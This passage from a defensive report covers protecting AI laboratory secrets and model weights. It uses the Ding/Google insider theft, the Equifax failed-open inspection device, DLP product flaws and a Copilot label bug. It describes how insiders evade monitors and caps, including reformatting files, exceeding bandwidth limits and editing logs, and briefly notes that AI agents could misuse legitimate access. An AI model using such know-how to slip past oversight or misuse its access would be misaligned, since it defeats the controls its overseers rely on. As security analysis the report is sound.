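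Most of the field is at an earlier stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes many of the approaches as not yet ready to deploy at scale. One of them is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical certificate that a computation was correct, which would remove the need for a trusted machine to repeat it. The computation these proofs require has been falling, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

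### Why checking a process can work better

A register of sensitive data lists what must not leave. A thief needs only one useful form of the data that isn't on the list, and both documents and weights can take an unlimited number of forms. Inference verification instead compares what leaves with what the server should have sent. Each prompt and seed has one correct answer, or a few that rounding could explain, and any other output has to be accounted for. The laboratory doesn't need to guess whether the thief has rounded, compressed or encrypted the weights, because none of these changes which tokens are correct.

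Lampson's idea of a bill that customers can calculate for themselves relies on the same reasoning. Borders and Prakash could apply it only partly to web traffic, because their software could not predict which link a person would click. By contrast, a laboratory that has logged the prompt and the seed can work out what a model server should send.

This comparison works only for a repeatable process. A laboratory can't recompute what an engineer should have written, so for emails, research notes and code it must rely on fingerprints and the other methods that examine the data itself. Even a model server sends out some data that no other machine can reproduce, such as exact times, chip temperatures and fan speeds. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would limit how much of this data may leave, and an inspector could enforce the limits by checking the logged traffic.

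## Insiders with legitimate access

A trusted machine can check a model server's output by recomputing it, but it cannot compute what an engineer should have done with a design document. To catch a dishonest engineer, a laboratory therefore has to look for suspicious behaviour by someone with legitimate access. Google was monitoring for such behaviour when one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, moved more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, and the company took 19 months to find out.

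### Why access checks miss insiders

Most security systems check two things before someone can open a protected file. Authentication confirms who the person is, usually with a password and a second factor such as a code on a phone. Authorization confirms that the person's job entitles them to the file. An outsider has to defeat at least one of these checks, and the attempt often leaves traces, such as failed logins or a login from an unfamiliar device. An insider who steals a file passes both checks with their own valid access, which leaves no such traces, and then moves the file somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

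Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal a file, but it does not stop those who still have access from stealing it. These people also have many legitimate reasons to open the file as part of their work.

Behaviour monitoring tries to make up for this by comparing what people do with what they normally do. The software collects records of logins, opened files, uploads and badge scans, and builds a baseline for each person or for everyone in the same job. It then scores departures from the baseline. Suppose an engineer uploads an average of 10 files a day to outside services, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 4. On a day with 30 uploads, the score is

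(30 − 10) / 4 = 5

People have deadlines, change projects and clear out old folders, so their working days don't follow a bell curve. A score of five standard deviations is therefore more common than a bell curve would imply, and is little more than a reason to look. The software usually combines several weak signs, such as a large upload and a recent resignation, and sends the cases with the highest combined scores to an analyst. The call centre alert described earlier is a simple version of this with a fixed threshold.

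A baseline describes usual behaviour, which may differ from what the organisation permits. If someone was already copying files when the software measured the baseline, the copying looks normal. Comparing people with their colleagues helps, but it works better in a call centre, where everyone does much the same job, than in a research laboratory. A researcher who joins a new project may open hundreds of unfamiliar files in a week.

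AI agents with their own accounts and permissions pose the same problem, because an agent that misuses its access also passes every login check.

### Google's controls and Ding's uploads

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics processors (GPUs) run machine learning efficiently in Google's data centres. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the first indictment in the case, lists Google's defences in some detail. Prosecutors had reason to include them because US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

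Google had a data loss prevention system that monitored and logged certain transfers into and out of its network. The company identified each device before letting it connect, required two-factor authentication, and logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and human analysts regularly checked a database of badge scans, login addresses and authentication records. If an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee logged in from another, for instance, the system would alert security staff. Within the network, only employees whose duties related to the trade secrets could open them.

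Ding, one of those employees, began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022, and continued at intervals until May 2, 2023. He changed the files' format before uploading them, which prosecutors said helped him evade immediate detection.

The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The first indictment listed more than 500 files. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, a February 2025 press release, there were more than 1,000, covering seven categories of trade secret. By the end of the case, the government's figure was 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets.

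These secrets concerned the hardware and software for training and running large models, including the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the seven categories included model weights.

Ding uploaded many of the 1,255 documents early in the period. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, reports that he uploaded 129 files on the first day and had uploaded nearly 600 by the third month, including 55 of the 105 alleged trade secrets. The average over the whole period was fewer than four documents a day, which could pass for ordinary work, but behaviour monitoring should be able to detect the early surge. It would have needed to do so quickly, because an alarm after three months would have come too late for about half of the alleged secrets.

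Google had evidence of the uploads in its logs all along. If its software never raised an alert, detection failed. If it did and nobody followed up, Google needed more analysts or better instructions for them, and a more sensitive detector might have made things worse by adding to their workload.

### The first investigation

Google also did not know about Ding's work for two other companies. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. Ding spent five months in China from late October and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build software for managing clusters of AI chips. On November 24 he presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing.

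On December 2, 2023, Ding uploaded more files (66, according to The Wire China) to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit his colleagues.

Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator at Google, interviewed Ding by video on December 8. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no other job. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the non-public Google information in his possession, and Fuller closed the case.

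Surprisingly, Google caught 66 files after missing 129 in one day the year before. The employee information may have triggered the alert, since content inspection generally recognizes personal data more easily than chip designs. Google may also have improved its monitoring since then. Either way, the software worked this time, but the investigation that followed dealt with the 66 files and failed to discover the earlier ones.

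This mistake probably did Google considerable harm. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on December 26, so he must have downloaded them after the interview and the signed statement. A search of his upload history on December 8 might have revealed the theft before he downloaded the files.

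Around December 29, Google learned of the presentation in Beijing. It locked Ding's laptop remotely, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Investigators also reviewed security footage and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when Ding was in China. Google's monitoring relied on badge records, which falsely showed him at work on those days.

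The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

The Standard's *Ex Googler charged by US with espionage to boost AI in China* reports a Google spokesperson's statement that Ding had acted alone and that the company had acted quickly once it discovered the problem. The second claim fairly describes the last days of December, but by then 19 months had passed since the first upload and almost eight since the last of the main series. The logs let Google reconstruct the theft and helped convict Ding, but they did not stop any of those files from leaving.

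A laboratory could therefore adopt a rule that when an employee with access to important secrets triggers a credible alert, investigators search everything that person has sent out, as far back as the logs go, before they accept an explanation. The rule would be inexpensive because it would apply only to alerts that had already led to an interview.

DTEX (2026), which sells monitoring software, says the warning signs in Ding's case included that he gathered valuable technical files over a long period and took an interest in material that matched the priorities of a Chinese talent programme. The first sign is plausible. The second would be of little use at an AI company, because Ding's job was to work on the systems the programme wanted, and many of his colleagues might have matched the same description. Warning signs are also much easier to pick out when one already knows who the thief was.

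### Conviction, partial acquittal and appeals

On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after an 11-day trial. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

His lawyers had not disputed the copying. They argued that the files were personal notes to help him remember his work, and that people in Silicon Valley commonly start companies while employed at large ones. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the documents to anyone. In closing arguments, the defence said there was also no evidence that he had meant to use them for his startup or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

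Judge Vince Chhabria eventually accepted the last part of that argument. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria pointed out that the main uploads had ended by spring 2023, while the evidence of Ding's plans to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that September and October. In June 2026 he refused Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but put off the espionage question, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 he overturned Ding's seven convictions for economic espionage and upheld the seven for trade-secret theft.

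On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department has appealed to have the espionage counts reinstated (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding has appealed his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

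On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies: Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a startup programme that had invested in Zhisuan; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry objected the next day, saying the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Ding's sentence was short compared with some others. In a case outside AI, an engineer named Chenguang Gong, who had transferred more than 3,600 files, pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. Those files concerned sensors for detecting missile launches, so the cases aren't directly comparable. Still, a year in prison may not deter someone who expects to build a valuable company with what they take, and a laboratory shouldn't rely on the courts to prevent theft.

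The espionage ruling also shows why it is safer to base a monitoring rule on the transfer than on the motive. The court had Ding's private messages, travel records and investor slides, and the judge still found that the evidence did not prove what Ding intended when he took the files. A security analyst who sees an unusual upload has far less evidence. If the rule bans all transfers of confidential files to personal accounts, the analyst can stop the upload without deciding whether the employee is a spy, a future competitor or someone keeping notes.

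### Suspected thefts at TSMC, xAI and OpenAI

Companies sometimes find a suspected thief through monitoring, without a tip. In August 2025 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, said that its routine monitoring had detected unauthorized activity and led it to a possible leak of trade secrets. This suggests that behaviour monitoring can work on technical staff with legitimate access. But a company may still detect a leak too late to keep the secret, as Google did.

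In the same month, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, alleging that the engineer had taken confidential information about its Grok chatbot before leaving to join OpenAI. The lawsuit gives xAI's side of the dispute, so it is better evidence of what laboratories worry about than of what the engineer did.

TechSpot reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested on October 9, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had gained access to model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who think the alleged attempt shows that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

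If the accusation is true, none of the DLP tools discussed so far would have helped. They inspect files, clipboards and network traffic, while a hidden recorder picks up speech and its owner can carry it out of the building. The relevant defences are physical, such as restricting who can enter the room and searching it for devices. A recording of a meeting would not contain model weights, but executives may well discuss research results, security plans and unreleased models there.

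### Thefts that nobody has noticed

These cases are not a reliable guide to insider theft in general, because only thefts that somebody noticed can become public. Suppose insiders commit 100 thefts, 20 of them carelessly and 80 carefully, and employers discover half of the careless thefts but only one in 20 of the careful ones. Employers would then know of 10 careless thefts and 4 careful ones, even though most of the thefts were careful.

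| Kind of theft | Actual number | Chance of discovery | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Careful | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 14 |

Someone who studied the 14 discovered cases would conclude that about 70% of thieves are careless, when the true figure is 20%. They might then recommend controls that work mainly against careless people. The real proportions are unknown and could be much less extreme, but discovered cases will overstate the share of careless thieves whenever careful ones are harder to catch.

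Ding seems to belong in the first row. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding's behaviour was unusually blatant because he advertised Google's technology while looking for investors. In August the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Google found the main series of uploads only after it heard about a presentation Ding had given in public, so it might not have caught someone who took the same files and kept quiet. Similarly, General Electric began investigating Xiaoqing Zheng only after a tip from the FBI.

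Companies also handle most insider incidents internally, according to the survey that Hanley and colleagues cite. A laboratory has particular reasons to keep a theft quiet, since the news could alarm customers and investors and show other thieves where the weaknesses are.

None of these cases shows an employee removing a frontier model's weights from a laboratory. That is the most reassuring fact about weights, but it is subject to the same bias. RAND counted two leaks in 2024, both apparently by people who had legitimate access to a copy of the model but not to the laboratory's own servers. Meta's model leaked after the company gave it to approved outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks became known because the files appeared on the public internet, but a competitor or government that obtained weights through an insider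 would have good reason to run them in private.

The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that insiders haven't stolen frontier weights. It is somewhat stronger evidence that no insider has stolen and published them, because a public working copy of a leading model would be hard to miss.

### Documents, code and weights

Ding's method of theft would be hard to repeat with model weights because they are so large. Even at a generous one megabyte per page, his 14,000 pages would take up 14 gigabytes, less than 1% of a two-terabyte set of weights. At his average pace, uploading two terabytes would have taken about 135 years. Under a cap of 250 kilobits per second, stealing one terabyte would take a year, but Ding could have uploaded all of the documents in about five days.

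Behaviour monitoring should also work better on weights than it did on Google's documents. Ding's job required him to read chip specifications, so an analyst would have had to tell harmful reading from useful reading. By contrast, few people ever need to copy a complete set of weights, and on most days no copy should leave a weight server. A monitor can therefore report every attempt without a subtle statistical baseline, and there should be few enough attempts for somebody to investigate each one properly.

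| | Technical documents, as in the Ding case | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Staff open and copy them daily | Programs load them; people rarely copy them |
| Sign of theft | Unusual amounts or destinations | Almost any unplanned copy |
| Effect of a cap on outgoing data | Very little | Large |
| Value of a small part | Often high | Usually low |

These advantages depend on how often the laboratory's researchers copy checkpoints. If hundreds of them routinely make copies in their own folders to run experiments, one more copy looks normal and the monitor has the same problem as Google's. A laboratory therefore has to reduce routine copying before it can treat a copy as a warning.

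The more dangerous insider at a laboratory is an engineer who runs the controls. Someone who maintains the weight servers may be able to raise a cap, approve an exception or change what the logs record. Anthropic does not intend its protections to stop insiders with this kind of access. Behaviour monitoring can help if it covers changes to the controls as well as data movements, and if the administrators it monitors cannot edit its records. Laboratories can also require a second person to approve changes to the controls.

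The Ding case applies almost directly to research methods and code. The files are small, many people need them, and part of their value is what readers remember. In August 2022 the chairman of Rongshu asked Ding about the confidentiality of an internal Google library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. Whatever the law says, no monitoring tool can stop an engineer from remembering how something works. A laboratory can only divide research into compartments to limit how much each person learns.

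### Staff trust and whistleblowing

Monitoring also burdens employees, nearly all of whom are honest. Recording their screens, messages and working hours can make them feel distrusted by their employer, and some will leave for a laboratory that watches them less. Monitoring may also weaken security, because employees will find more ways around the rules if it makes ordinary work slower or more stressful. They may also be slower to admit mistakes that the security team needs to know about.

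These burdens can fall more heavily on some employees than others. Google automatically limited the network access of employees travelling to certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. There is a reasonable security argument for this, but a system that scores foreign travel, foreign contacts or an interest in strategic technology will produce more alerts about employees with family abroad. The Wire China cites the Justice Department's China Initiative, under which prosecutors brought mostly unsuccessful cases against academics of Chinese origin. The Biden administration ended it in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. AI laboratories recruit heavily from abroad, so unfair suspicion could drive away talent and make colleagues less willing to report real concerns.

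Whistleblowers are a harder problem because behaviour monitoring can't easily distinguish them from thieves. An employee who believes that a laboratory is hiding a safety failure may collect internal documents over several weeks, save copies outside the company and speak to a regulator or a journalist. Ding told Google that he had saved files as evidence of his work. His explanation was misleading, but another employee might give a similar one truthfully.

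A laboratory that investigates every such pattern may discourage people from reporting dangers, even if it never intends to punish them. The managers whose conduct is in question might also learn who has been collecting evidence. To reduce these risks, the laboratory can have a team that doesn't answer to those managers review alerts, limit what the team may use the alerts for, and give staff an unmonitored way to report concerns. These measures need outside checks to be credible, since employees can't see how the team uses its records.

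Strict monitoring interferes with whistleblowing much less when it covers weights than when it covers documents and messages. A whistleblower may need an email, a test result or a risk assessment, but would rarely need a copy of the model, so a laboratory can monitor every attempt to copy weights very strictly without recording what all its employees read and write. Monitoring documents and messages just as strictly would catch some thefts like Ding's, but it would damage trust much more and would be more likely to silence people who have something important to report.

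## Misconfiguration, false alarms and flaws in the monitoring tools

A control's design is weak evidence that it is working on a particular day. When attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, its device for inspecting encrypted traffic had stopped doing so months earlier, and nobody had noticed. Google's logs, by contrast, did record Linwei Ding's uploads, though the company took 19 months to act on them.

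### The expired certificate at Equifax

The Equifax breach began with a flaw in Apache Struts, a common toolkit for building web applications. The US government publicized the flaw on March 8, 2017, according to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency. Equifax circulated the warning to its administrators, but its mailing list was out of date and the people responsible for one vulnerable server never received it. A week later the company scanned its network for the flaw but missed that server. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Equifax had not configured the scan to check every place that might use the software.

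On May 13 attackers used the flaw to get into the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 databases unrelated to the website. They ran about 9,000 queries, which found unencrypted personal data 265 times, according to a congressional report quoted by Tech Monitor, a technology news site. They sent the data out in small batches over ordinary encrypted web connections for about 76 days.

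Equifax's inspection device should have been reading those connections, but the digital certificate it needed to do so had expired. The device then let all the traffic through unread instead of blocking it.

On July 29 an administrator found the problem during routine equipment checks and replaced the certificate. Once inspection restarted, the administrator noticed commands that were not part of normal operations. Equifax blocked the source addresses and took the website offline the next day. The device evidently worked when it was on, so it might well have exposed the attackers in May if it had been on then.

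Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been expired. Equifax officials told GAO that it had expired about 10 months before the breach, and the FTC also gives 10 months. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), which summarizes an investigation by the committee's Republican staff, gives 19 months.

The figures probably differ partly because the counts stop at different dates. GAO counts to the start of the breach in May 2017, which puts the expiry around July 2016. The committee seems to count until Equifax replaced the certificate in late July 2017, which puts the expiry around the end of 2015. Counting to late July would raise GAO's 10 months to about 12 and a half, which still leaves a gap of more than six months.

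The two investigations also used different evidence. GAO relied on Equifax's officials and documents and did not independently verify the company's controls. The committee's staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages and interviewed three former employees. The staff found that Equifax had let over 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains, so the two accounts may describe different certificates. Either way, the traffic went uninspected for at least ten months before the theft began.

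A cruder control, a limit on how often anyone could query Equifax's databases, might have worked without any certificate, because a program can count queries without decrypting anything. Equifax officials told GAO that the company had set no such limit, and that 9,000 queries were many more than normal operations would need.

### One theft among a million transfers

Equifax's device raised no alarms. A tool that raises too many can be almost as useless, even if it is quite accurate.

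Suppose that an office makes 1,000,000 transfers a day and one of them is a theft. Its DLP tool detects 99% of thefts and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless transfer in 1,000. The number of false alarms per day is

999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The tool will probably flag the theft as well, but the chance that any particular alarm is the real one is only

0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1%

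Thefts are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless transfers produces far more false alarms than real ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alarm, 1,000 alarms take 167 hours, which is an eight-hour day's work for about 21 analysts. An organisation with too few analysts will either check the alarms hastily or make the tool less sensitive, and both make it easier to miss a theft.

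Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely help. To reach one false alarm a day, the tool would have to wrongly flag only one harmless transfer in a million. Content classifiers wrongly flag far more than that. The best one in Dobrovolskyi's test flagged 2% of harmless documents, which would mean 20,000 false alarms a day in this office.

The other way to reduce false alarms is to reduce the number of transfers. If a laboratory's weight servers make only 1,000 permitted transfers a day and the network blocks everything else, the same tool raises about one false alarm a day.

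| | 1,000,000 transfers a day | 1,000 transfers a day |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per day | About 1,000 | About 1 |
| Time to check them, at ten minutes each | 167 hours | 10 minutes |
| Chance that an alarm is real, with one theft a day | 0.1% | 50% |
| False alarms per year | About 365,000 | About 365 |

A laboratory is likely to face far fewer than one theft a day. With one theft a year, even the quiet servers would produce about 365 false alarms for each real one. Somebody could still investigate every alarm properly, perhaps for an hour each, but that would be hopeless with 365,000. The remaining danger is that an analyst who has closed 200 false alarms in a row will get bored and expect the next one to be false too.

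Organisations can also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If their mistakes were unrelated, the false-positive rate would fall to one in a million (0.1% of 0.1%), while the detection rate would fall only to about 98%. In practice the mistakes are usually related. For example, a legitimate backup to a new data centre is unusual in size, destination and timing, so it is likely to set off both detectors.

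The 99% detection rate is also optimistic if the thief disguises the data, and investigating every alarm won't reveal a theft that didn't trigger one.

### Vulnerabilities in DLP products

A DLP tool has to read confidential data to protect it, and it often has full control of the computer it runs on. Someone who takes over the tool may get the same access.

In 2007 Monti and Moniz, two researchers at the small security company Matasano, looked for security flaws in several leading DLP products, giving the number of products only as "4-8". *Defeating Extrusion Detection*, the slides of their talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports "tens" of vulnerabilities, with no product completely free of them. Some exposed sensitive information, and others would have let an attacker take over the monitoring software on employees' computers or the console administrators use to control it.

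The researchers could not describe the real products because of non-disclosure agreements and unpatched flaws, so they described an invented one. Its server kept copies of files that had set off alarms, as evidence for investigators. This archive therefore contained only confidential material, already separated from everything else. An intruder could also forge or erase the records, which would make them useless for working out what had been stolen.

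Zach Lanier and Kelly Lum later reviewed DLP products in two rounds. *Stay out of the kitchen* (Lanier, 2015) covered products from Trend Micro, Sophos and Websense and an open-source tool called OpenDLP. *The Kitchen's Finally Burned Down* (Lanier and Lum, 2016) added four smaller vendors, which it left unnamed for legal and public-relations reasons. Across both rounds, Lanier and Lum found that the vendors had taken few or no steps to harden their Linux-based appliances, such as limiting what each program could do. Much of the software ran with more privileges than it should have, and some of it included outdated components. With one product, someone who controlled the management server could take over the devices it managed.

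Lanier and Lum found only a few minor problems in the web interface of Sophos's network appliance. They found very little in the unnamed product on which they spent the most effort. A careful vendor can evidently do much better than the worst of these products.

Both sets of findings come from conference slides by people who were looking for bugs, and vendors have probably fixed these flaws. The findings don't show how many products on sale in 2026 have serious vulnerabilities. But there is still reason for concern, because modern tools read hundreds of file formats, and the code for each one has to handle files that an attacker may have written. As Lanier and Lum put it, "Every new piece of infrastructure is additional attack surface", meaning that it gives an attacker one more thing to try.

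They also found that many DLP products use the same third-party component to read documents. A laboratory that buys a second product in case the first has a flaw may therefore end up with the same flaw in both.

Matasano's researchers said DLP was very good at catching accidents, but they considered access controls, encryption and sensible limits on what a company collects and keeps more effective against leaks in general.

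### Copilot and the confidential emails

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email confidential and set a DLP rule that stops Copilot Chat, the built-in AI assistant, from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft's software stopped the rule from working on emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, although customers had set it up correctly.

Customers first reported the problem on January 21, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In a February 3 advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" and acknowledged that Copilot was "incorrectly" processing the labelled emails. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but had not finished by the middle of the month, according to TechRepublic's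 *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. The UK's National Health Service was among the organisations that noticed the fault. Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the fault affected.

Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorized to see, as McMahon reported for the BBC in *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*. That makes it much less serious than a leak to outsiders, since Copilot was mostly summarizing people's own emails. But some organizations had set a rule to stop an AI tool from processing this material at all, and for at least two weeks the rule did not fully work.

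Equifax could have found its expired certificate by checking the expiry date. The Copilot mistake was in Microsoft's code, so a customer who reviewed every setting would have found nothing wrong. The customer could have discovered the mistake only by testing the rule on a labelled email in one of the two folders.

### The same failures at an AI laboratory

None of these failures depended on what the data was, so AI laboratories are just as exposed to them. Their certificates also expire, and their vendors also make mistakes. Even a cap on outgoing traffic, which needs no certificate, can be set incorrectly. If an administrator entered 250 kilobytes per second instead of 250 kilobits, stealing a terabyte would take about six and a half weeks rather than a year.

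Laboratories have an advantage in choosing what happens when a control breaks. Equifax's device failed open, meaning that traffic kept flowing without inspection. If it had failed closed and blocked the traffic, the disputes website would have stopped working and somebody would have fixed the certificate quickly. Many companies prefer to fail open because they lose customers during an outage. A server that holds weights and makes few transfers can fail closed with much less disruption, and complaints from engineers whose transfers are blocked will fairly reliably reveal that a control has broken. The choice is harder for servers that answer the public, where failing closed would interrupt the service.

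A laboratory needs to be more careful with monitoring software than an ordinary office does. A DLP tool that inspects files on a weight server has to be able to read the weights. If the vendor or the management console can also send the tool new software, anyone who takes over either one may be able to reach the weights. A tool that saves a copy of every file that sets off an alarm could put a copy of the weights in a less secure archive. The laboratory can avoid this by recording only the file's size, hash and destination.

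Some monitors do not need access to the weights. An intruder who takes over a device that only counts outgoing bytes might be able to switch off the cap on outgoing data but would not find the weights there. A verification server, however, holds a copy of the model, so the laboratory has to protect it as strictly as the main servers, which is easier when there are fewer such machines.

### Testing controls while they are in use

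The most direct test is to send out a harmless file that should set off an alarm and see whether it does. The file can contain made-up confidential text to test the monitoring of documents, or random numbers in the same format and size as a checkpoint to test the monitoring of weights. The laboratory should also try to exceed its cap on outbound data and measure how fast the data leaves.

If a control breaks at a random time, a test will on average find the fault after half the interval between tests. That is six months for a yearly audit and 12 hours for a daily test. A daily test of Equifax's device with encrypted traffic would have revealed the expired certificate within a day.

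The tests have to cover each route separately. Copilot ignored labels in only two folders, so a test with an email in the inbox would have missed the fault. The laboratory should also repeat the tests after every software update, since an update can break a working rule.

A complete lack of alarms is also worth investigating. According to Tech Monitor, 67 of Equifax's web applications could not have generated any intrusion alerts for almost two years. Suppose a working detector raises one false alarm a day on average, at random times. The chance that it will raise none for ten days is

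e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. A quiet fortnight is therefore much more likely to mean that the detector has broken.

Laboratories also need to test whether their monitoring tools work. Equifax scanned for the Apache Struts flaw, but the scan missed it. An organisation can check a scanner by putting a known flaw on an isolated test machine and seeing whether the scanner finds it. Keeping a list of certificates, with automatic warnings before they expire, would be even simpler. GAO reports that after the breach Equifax said it had added a tool that detects misconfigurations and notifies administrators, though GAO did not assess how well it worked.

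Before installing a DLP product, the laboratory can hire outside testers to attack it. Lanier and Lum complained that vendors had left in flaws an automated scanner could find, so even a basic check may be worthwhile. Unannounced tests can show how long analysts take to respond to an alarm, and may keep them from assuming that every alarm is false.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that a control will stop a skilled thief, who may use a method the testers never tried. Tests can also catch a failure too late. Weekly tests are frequent enough if the theft would take 100 days without the control. But if a cap fails on a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte can leave in 13 minutes, and even an hourly test would probably miss it. On such a connection, the cap has to block all traffic when it fails, or the laboratory has to replace the connection with one physically too slow to carry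 the weights out.

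## Isolation, few copies and shared approval

A tool that inspects outgoing data has to be working at the moment of the theft, and the Equifax device was not. A laboratory can rely less on catching a theft in progress by deciding beforehand where the weights are stored, who can reach them and where the servers holding them can send data. These restrictions don't depend on software recognizing the weights as they leave.

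### Fewer copies, kept on servers

The simplest rule keeps weights on servers and off laptops. RAND introduces it at SL2, along with strong encryption and a separate system for the keys. At that level, researchers may still copy weights between servers, but the laboratory must either block copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, researchers cannot make extra copies. The laboratory keeps the weights in a few central locations, on machines not used for less secure work. A new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

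If the weights are never on employees' computers, the failures of DLP tools there don't expose them. None of the three products the Swiss team tested could stop malware with full control of a workstation, and one of the products Luft tested monitored only part of a USB hard drive. However, a laptop may still hold the passwords to the servers where the weights are stored.

Some laboratories may not have followed even this rule. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common.

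These restrictions hinder researchers most. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals reads the full weights, which its SL3 benchmark forbids on an ordinary network. It offers three alternatives. Researchers can use a few functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns text. They can run any code they like on a server that strictly limits its total output. Or they can work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room where nobody can bring storage devices in or out.

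### Fewer people, and two for each approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from accessing the weights alone. In the version Anthropic described in its 2025 report, an employee identifies themselves with a physical security key and gives a reason for the request. A second person must then authorize it, and the permission soon expires. Starting at SL3, RAND also calls for two people to approve any change to sensitive code, because someone who can rewrite the controls can bypass them without permission.

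Google's access checks could not stop Linwei Ding, because his own valid access was enough. If a second person must approve access, a thief also has to deceive, recruit or impersonate that person. The protection also depends on how many people have access. The table is based on each person independently having a 1% chance of being dishonest or losing control of their account. Its three group sizes come from RAND's SL3 benchmark, which would let 20 people make copies, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 100 run their own code with limited output.

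| People with access | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

The 1% is invented, but for any small number, requiring two people helps most when the group is small. The last column overstates the danger in one respect, since two compromised people are useful to a thief only if the same thief controls both. But it also leaves out the risk from honest colleagues who approve every request without reading it, since a thief who controls only one person could get a request past them.

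The number of people with access also affects how well output limits protect a model. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises laboratories to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size, which would cut the 20 months to two. A laboratory that followed both suggestions would want a smaller quota or fewer accounts.

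Two-person approval slows work down, and somebody has to be available to approve urgent work at night. Cutting the number of people with access to the weights is more contentious, and RAND's experts disagreed about how far to go.

### Blocking every destination by default

A server's network can block all connections except those to approved destinations. It checks only where the data is going, so encrypting or disguising the data does not get it through.

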